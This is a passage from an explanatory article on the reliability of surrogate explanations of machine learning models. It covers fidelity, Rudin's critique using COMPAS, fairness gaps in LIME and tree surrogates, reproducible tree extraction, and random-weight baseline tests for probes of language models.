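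All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The attention heads therefore provided evidence about how a network would treat unfamiliar strings that its outputs on familiar strings could not.

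Disabling parts of the network was a less reliable guide to its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. In networks with one type of error-tracking head, accuracy on unfamiliar strings improved.

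On unfamiliar strings, the output of a few single-layer networks depended only on the first bracket. No surrogate fitted to familiar strings could have captured this behavior. The networks can't have used the same rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

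## What high agreement does not prove

Suppose a bank's network approves applicants only if they have both a permanent job and a workplace pension. Of 1,000 past applicants, 495 have both, 495 have neither, 5 have only the job and 5 only the pension. One surrogate tree tests only for the job, and another only for the pension. Each agrees with the network on 995 applicants, or 99.5%, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer either tree.

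The trees differ as soon as one feature changes alone:

| Change | Network | Job tree | Pension tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither, gains a job | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Has neither, gains a pension | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Has both, loses the job | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Has both, loses the pension | refuse | approve | refuse |

Each tree matches the network on only two of the four changes. A refused applicant who reads the job tree might take a permanent job without a pension, and the network would refuse them again. This can happen even if the bank's future applicants are just like its past ones. A tree with both tests would match the network exactly, but the second test corrects only 5 cases in 1,000, so an algorithm with a size limit may leave it out. A surrogate with high agreement can therefore leave out a feature the model relies on.

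### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation fitted to a finished model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the model they describe. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, because its explanation is exactly what it computes.

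Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

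A small calculation shows how a linear surrogate can go wrong in this way. Suppose a risk score is 9 for everyone under 30 and 3 for everyone else. In group A, half the people are 20 years old and half are 60. In group B, everyone is 40. The linear surrogate

9 − 0.15 × age + 3 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

gives every person exactly the right score, so its R² is 1. Yet it adds three points for belonging to group A, and the real score ignores the group. A straight line can't follow the sudden drop at age 30, and the group term makes up the difference.

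Rudin offers a list of three rules as an alternative to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of those wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

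Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features. That is often true, but Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease network was 13.5 points more accurate than a tree fitted to the true labels. Better tree algorithms might have narrowed that gap, which is a good reason to require companies to report the comparison.

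### Replies to Rudin

A bank has both models' outputs for every applicant, so it can withhold the surrogate's explanation in the tenth of cases where they disagree. This weakens the argument about 90% agreement. The argument about different features is stronger, because comparing outputs on past applicants can't answer it. To answer it, the surrogate would also have to match the network on inputs with one feature changed at a time. Two models that agree on every possible input depend on the same features, although they may compute their outputs differently.

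People outside the organisation that runs a model usually can't replace it, but they may be able to audit it. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed a way to do this and tried it on COMPAS and Lending Club loan data, among others. They fit one transparent model to the black box's scores and another to the true outcomes, then compare the two. If age raises the score much more than it raises actual reoffending, for example, the difference is worth investigating. The method uses recorded scores, so auditors don't need to run the black box on new inputs. Tan and colleagues also devised a test for whether the data lack a feature that the black box uses, and concluded that ProPublica's data probably do. A missing feature matters for any surrogate, because a tree that can't test it will use whatever correlates with it.

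An imperfect surrogate can still help reveal a fault, because it only has to suggest what to test on the network itself. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. Rudin accepts that even an explanation fitted after training would have exposed this. Developers can then check the finding, for instance by erasing the word and running the image through the network again.

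*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpretable models simplify the world just as surrogates simplify a network, and that both can be useful if people measure the errors and state the limits. This is a fair defence of surrogates as a research tool, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who may be given a reason that played no part in the decision. Some critics call such explanations rationalisations, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that pessimism about them now prevails in medicine.

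Interpretable models can also give poor explanations. For example, a tree might first approve everyone with low debt, then approve anyone else with a high income. For an applicant with high debt and a high income, the path reads "debt is high and income is high, so approve", but the debt condition is redundant because anyone with a high income gets a loan. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, says that such redundancy can be arbitrarily large, and recommends computing explanations that provably guarantee the decision. "Has a permanent job" would not meet that standard for the bank's approvals, because the network refused five applicants with permanent jobs.

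### Average fidelity and gaps between groups

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured whether surrogates match a model equally well for different groups of people. The models being mimicked included networks with one hidden layer, trained on four datasets. The table gives results for LIME and small decision trees, in percentage points of label agreement. "Worst group" is how far the group with the lowest agreement falls below the average over all people. "Between groups" is the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups.

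| Prediction | Groups | LIME: worst group | LIME: between groups | Tree: worst group | Tree: between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Defendant reoffends | two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

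The gaps in agreement are small for patients and defendants but large for law students. Among law students of one racial group, the tree agrees with the network 11.5 percentage points less often than it does on average.

The group with worse explanations is sometimes the majority. With two groups, the worse group's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the cases. For LIME on the income data, the distance is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other group makes up about a third of the cases. The sex with worse explanations therefore makes up about two-thirds, and in this dataset that is men.

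Part of the reason may be that women are easier to match. The network predicts a high income for 20% of people, and its rate is about 16 points higher for men than for women, which works out at roughly 25% of men and 9% of women. A surrogate that always predicted a low income would therefore agree with the network on about 91% of women and 75% of men, a gap of 16 points. Label agreement can differ between groups just because the network's outputs vary more in one of them. LIME's gap is only 3.0 points by AUC, which measures how well the surrogate ranks people. Its outputs probably rank both men and women in nearly the right order but often fall on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off.

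These gaps matter most when someone uses the surrogate to check the network for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between two groups' approval rates in the surrogate equals the difference in the network plus the difference between the groups' average errors. An error here is the surrogate's output minus the network's. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate wrongly refuses 5% of men and wrongly approves 5% of women. The surrogate agrees with the network on 95% of each group, but it approves 55% of men and 45% of women, a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 20. To notice this, an auditor would have to compare approval rates as well as measure fidelity.

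Balagopalan and colleagues found no reliable way to reduce the gaps between groups. Giving badly matched samples more weight narrowed LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, and only at the 10% level. Fitting trees to equal numbers of cases from each group didn't help on most datasets. When they trained the law-school network to treat racial groups more alike, the tree's average gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

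They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a network and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in how often the officer decided correctly. The simulation's estimate of how much explanations influence the officer's decisions came from an earlier study of a different task, so it is weak evidence about real admissions.

### How many queries a stable tree needs

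When two trees fit a model almost equally well, the randomly generated inputs can determine which one analysts choose, as sometimes happened in Bastani and colleagues' experiments. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) describes a method that keeps generating inputs until another run would probably choose the same split.

At each node, the method compares the best split with its rivals. Let d be the difference between two splits' Gini scores, and let σ measure how much that difference varies from input to input. To keep the risk that a fresh sample reverses the order below a chosen level, the node needs about

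n = 2z²σ²/d²

inputs, where z is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With σ = 0.3, a difference of 0.01 requires about 4,900 inputs and a difference of 0.001 requires about 490,000. With several rivals, the method adds up the risks, which raises the number further.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether repeated extraction produces the same tree, using simulated data with five features and an almost tree-shaped pattern. They extracted a five-level tree from the same random forest 100 times. The tree had the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million inputs per node. With limits of 10,000 or 100,000, they got several different structures. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and barely changed with the limit, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the instability.

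A real example used 836 patients' answers to an 88-question survey for severe depression. With up to 500,000 generated patients per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. That tree uses each patient's answers to at most five questions, and its predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. Clinics could use the tree to screen patients even if chance had influenced its shape, but an analyst who wants to learn about the forest needs a result that other runs reproduce.

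*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extended the method to other kinds of surrogate and tested it on two cancer datasets, again with random forests as targets. The table shows how often the most common three-level tree appeared in 100 runs.

| Dataset | 1,000 inputs | Up to 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer cells | 11% | 94% |
| Mammograms | 44% | 100% |

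On the breast cancer data, the most common tree starts with the radius of the cell nucleus, and its main rival starts with the perimeter. The two measurements are almost interchangeable. With more inputs, the radius comes first nearly every time, but a tiny advantage is enough to cause that, so the result is not evidence that the forest ignores the perimeter. Repeated runs on one forest also don't show whether a forest trained on other patients would yield the same tree.

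### Explanations as answers to causal questions

In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after this experiment, points out that many methods for explaining networks likewise find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, obtained by fitting a surrogate that answers causal questions about the network.

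Such a question might be what the network would output if somebody changed one feature, or forced one hidden unit to a particular value. Researchers first choose which questions matter, which surrogates to allow and how to score a wrong answer. The surrogate's error is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, surrogate e's answer to q)

where D is the penalty for a mismatch. Ordinary fidelity is the case in which every question asks for the network's output on an unaltered input.

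In the bank example, suppose half the questions are about past applicants as they are, and the other half are split equally among the four changes in the table. The job tree is wrong on 0.5% of the first half and 50% of the second, so its overall error is about 25%. The pension tree has the same error, and the tree with both tests has none.

The same approach can separate explanations of a network's inner workings. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two hidden units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A surrogate that keeps only A matches every output, and so does one that keeps only B. Both are equally simple, so choosing the simpler one isn't possible. But if researchers force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the surrogate with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the surrogate with only A, leaving a surrogate that keeps both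 units.

When the evidence can't separate several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. An analyst of the breast cancer forest would show the radius tree and the perimeter tree side by side. Asking more questions can only shrink the set of surrogates that answer everything correctly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which questions will rule any out. Changing one feature alone can also create impossible inputs, such as a nucleus with a larger radius and an unchanged perimeter. Whether explanations are fair to different groups is also a causal question. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that observed data can't settle it without assumptions about what causes what.

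A correct answer about the network also doesn't establish how the world works. If losing the pension changes the bank's decision, that doesn't mean pensions make people repay their loans. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that scientists can't draw such conclusions even from a reliable model with a faithful explanation.

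To guard against dead salmons, the paper recommends running the same method on B copies of the network with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

The paper applied this test to probes, simple models that predict some property of the input from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies, although probes at later layers came closer to being so. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only probes at the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information about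 a word's grammatical category is already present in the numbers that represent the word at the input, and it survives passing through random layers.

Another test was whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. A probe could predict latitude and longitude from the input representations alone with an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training helped, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

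Analysts could run the same test on a surrogate tree by fitting trees of equal size to randomised copies of the target network. If those trees also scored high, the original tree's high agreement would be no evidence that the network learned a simple rule in training. The original tree would not be wrong, since a tree that matches a random copy is also a true description of that copy. Analysts also couldn't use the test to choose between the job tree and the pension tree, because both would outscore the trees fitted to random copies by the same margin.
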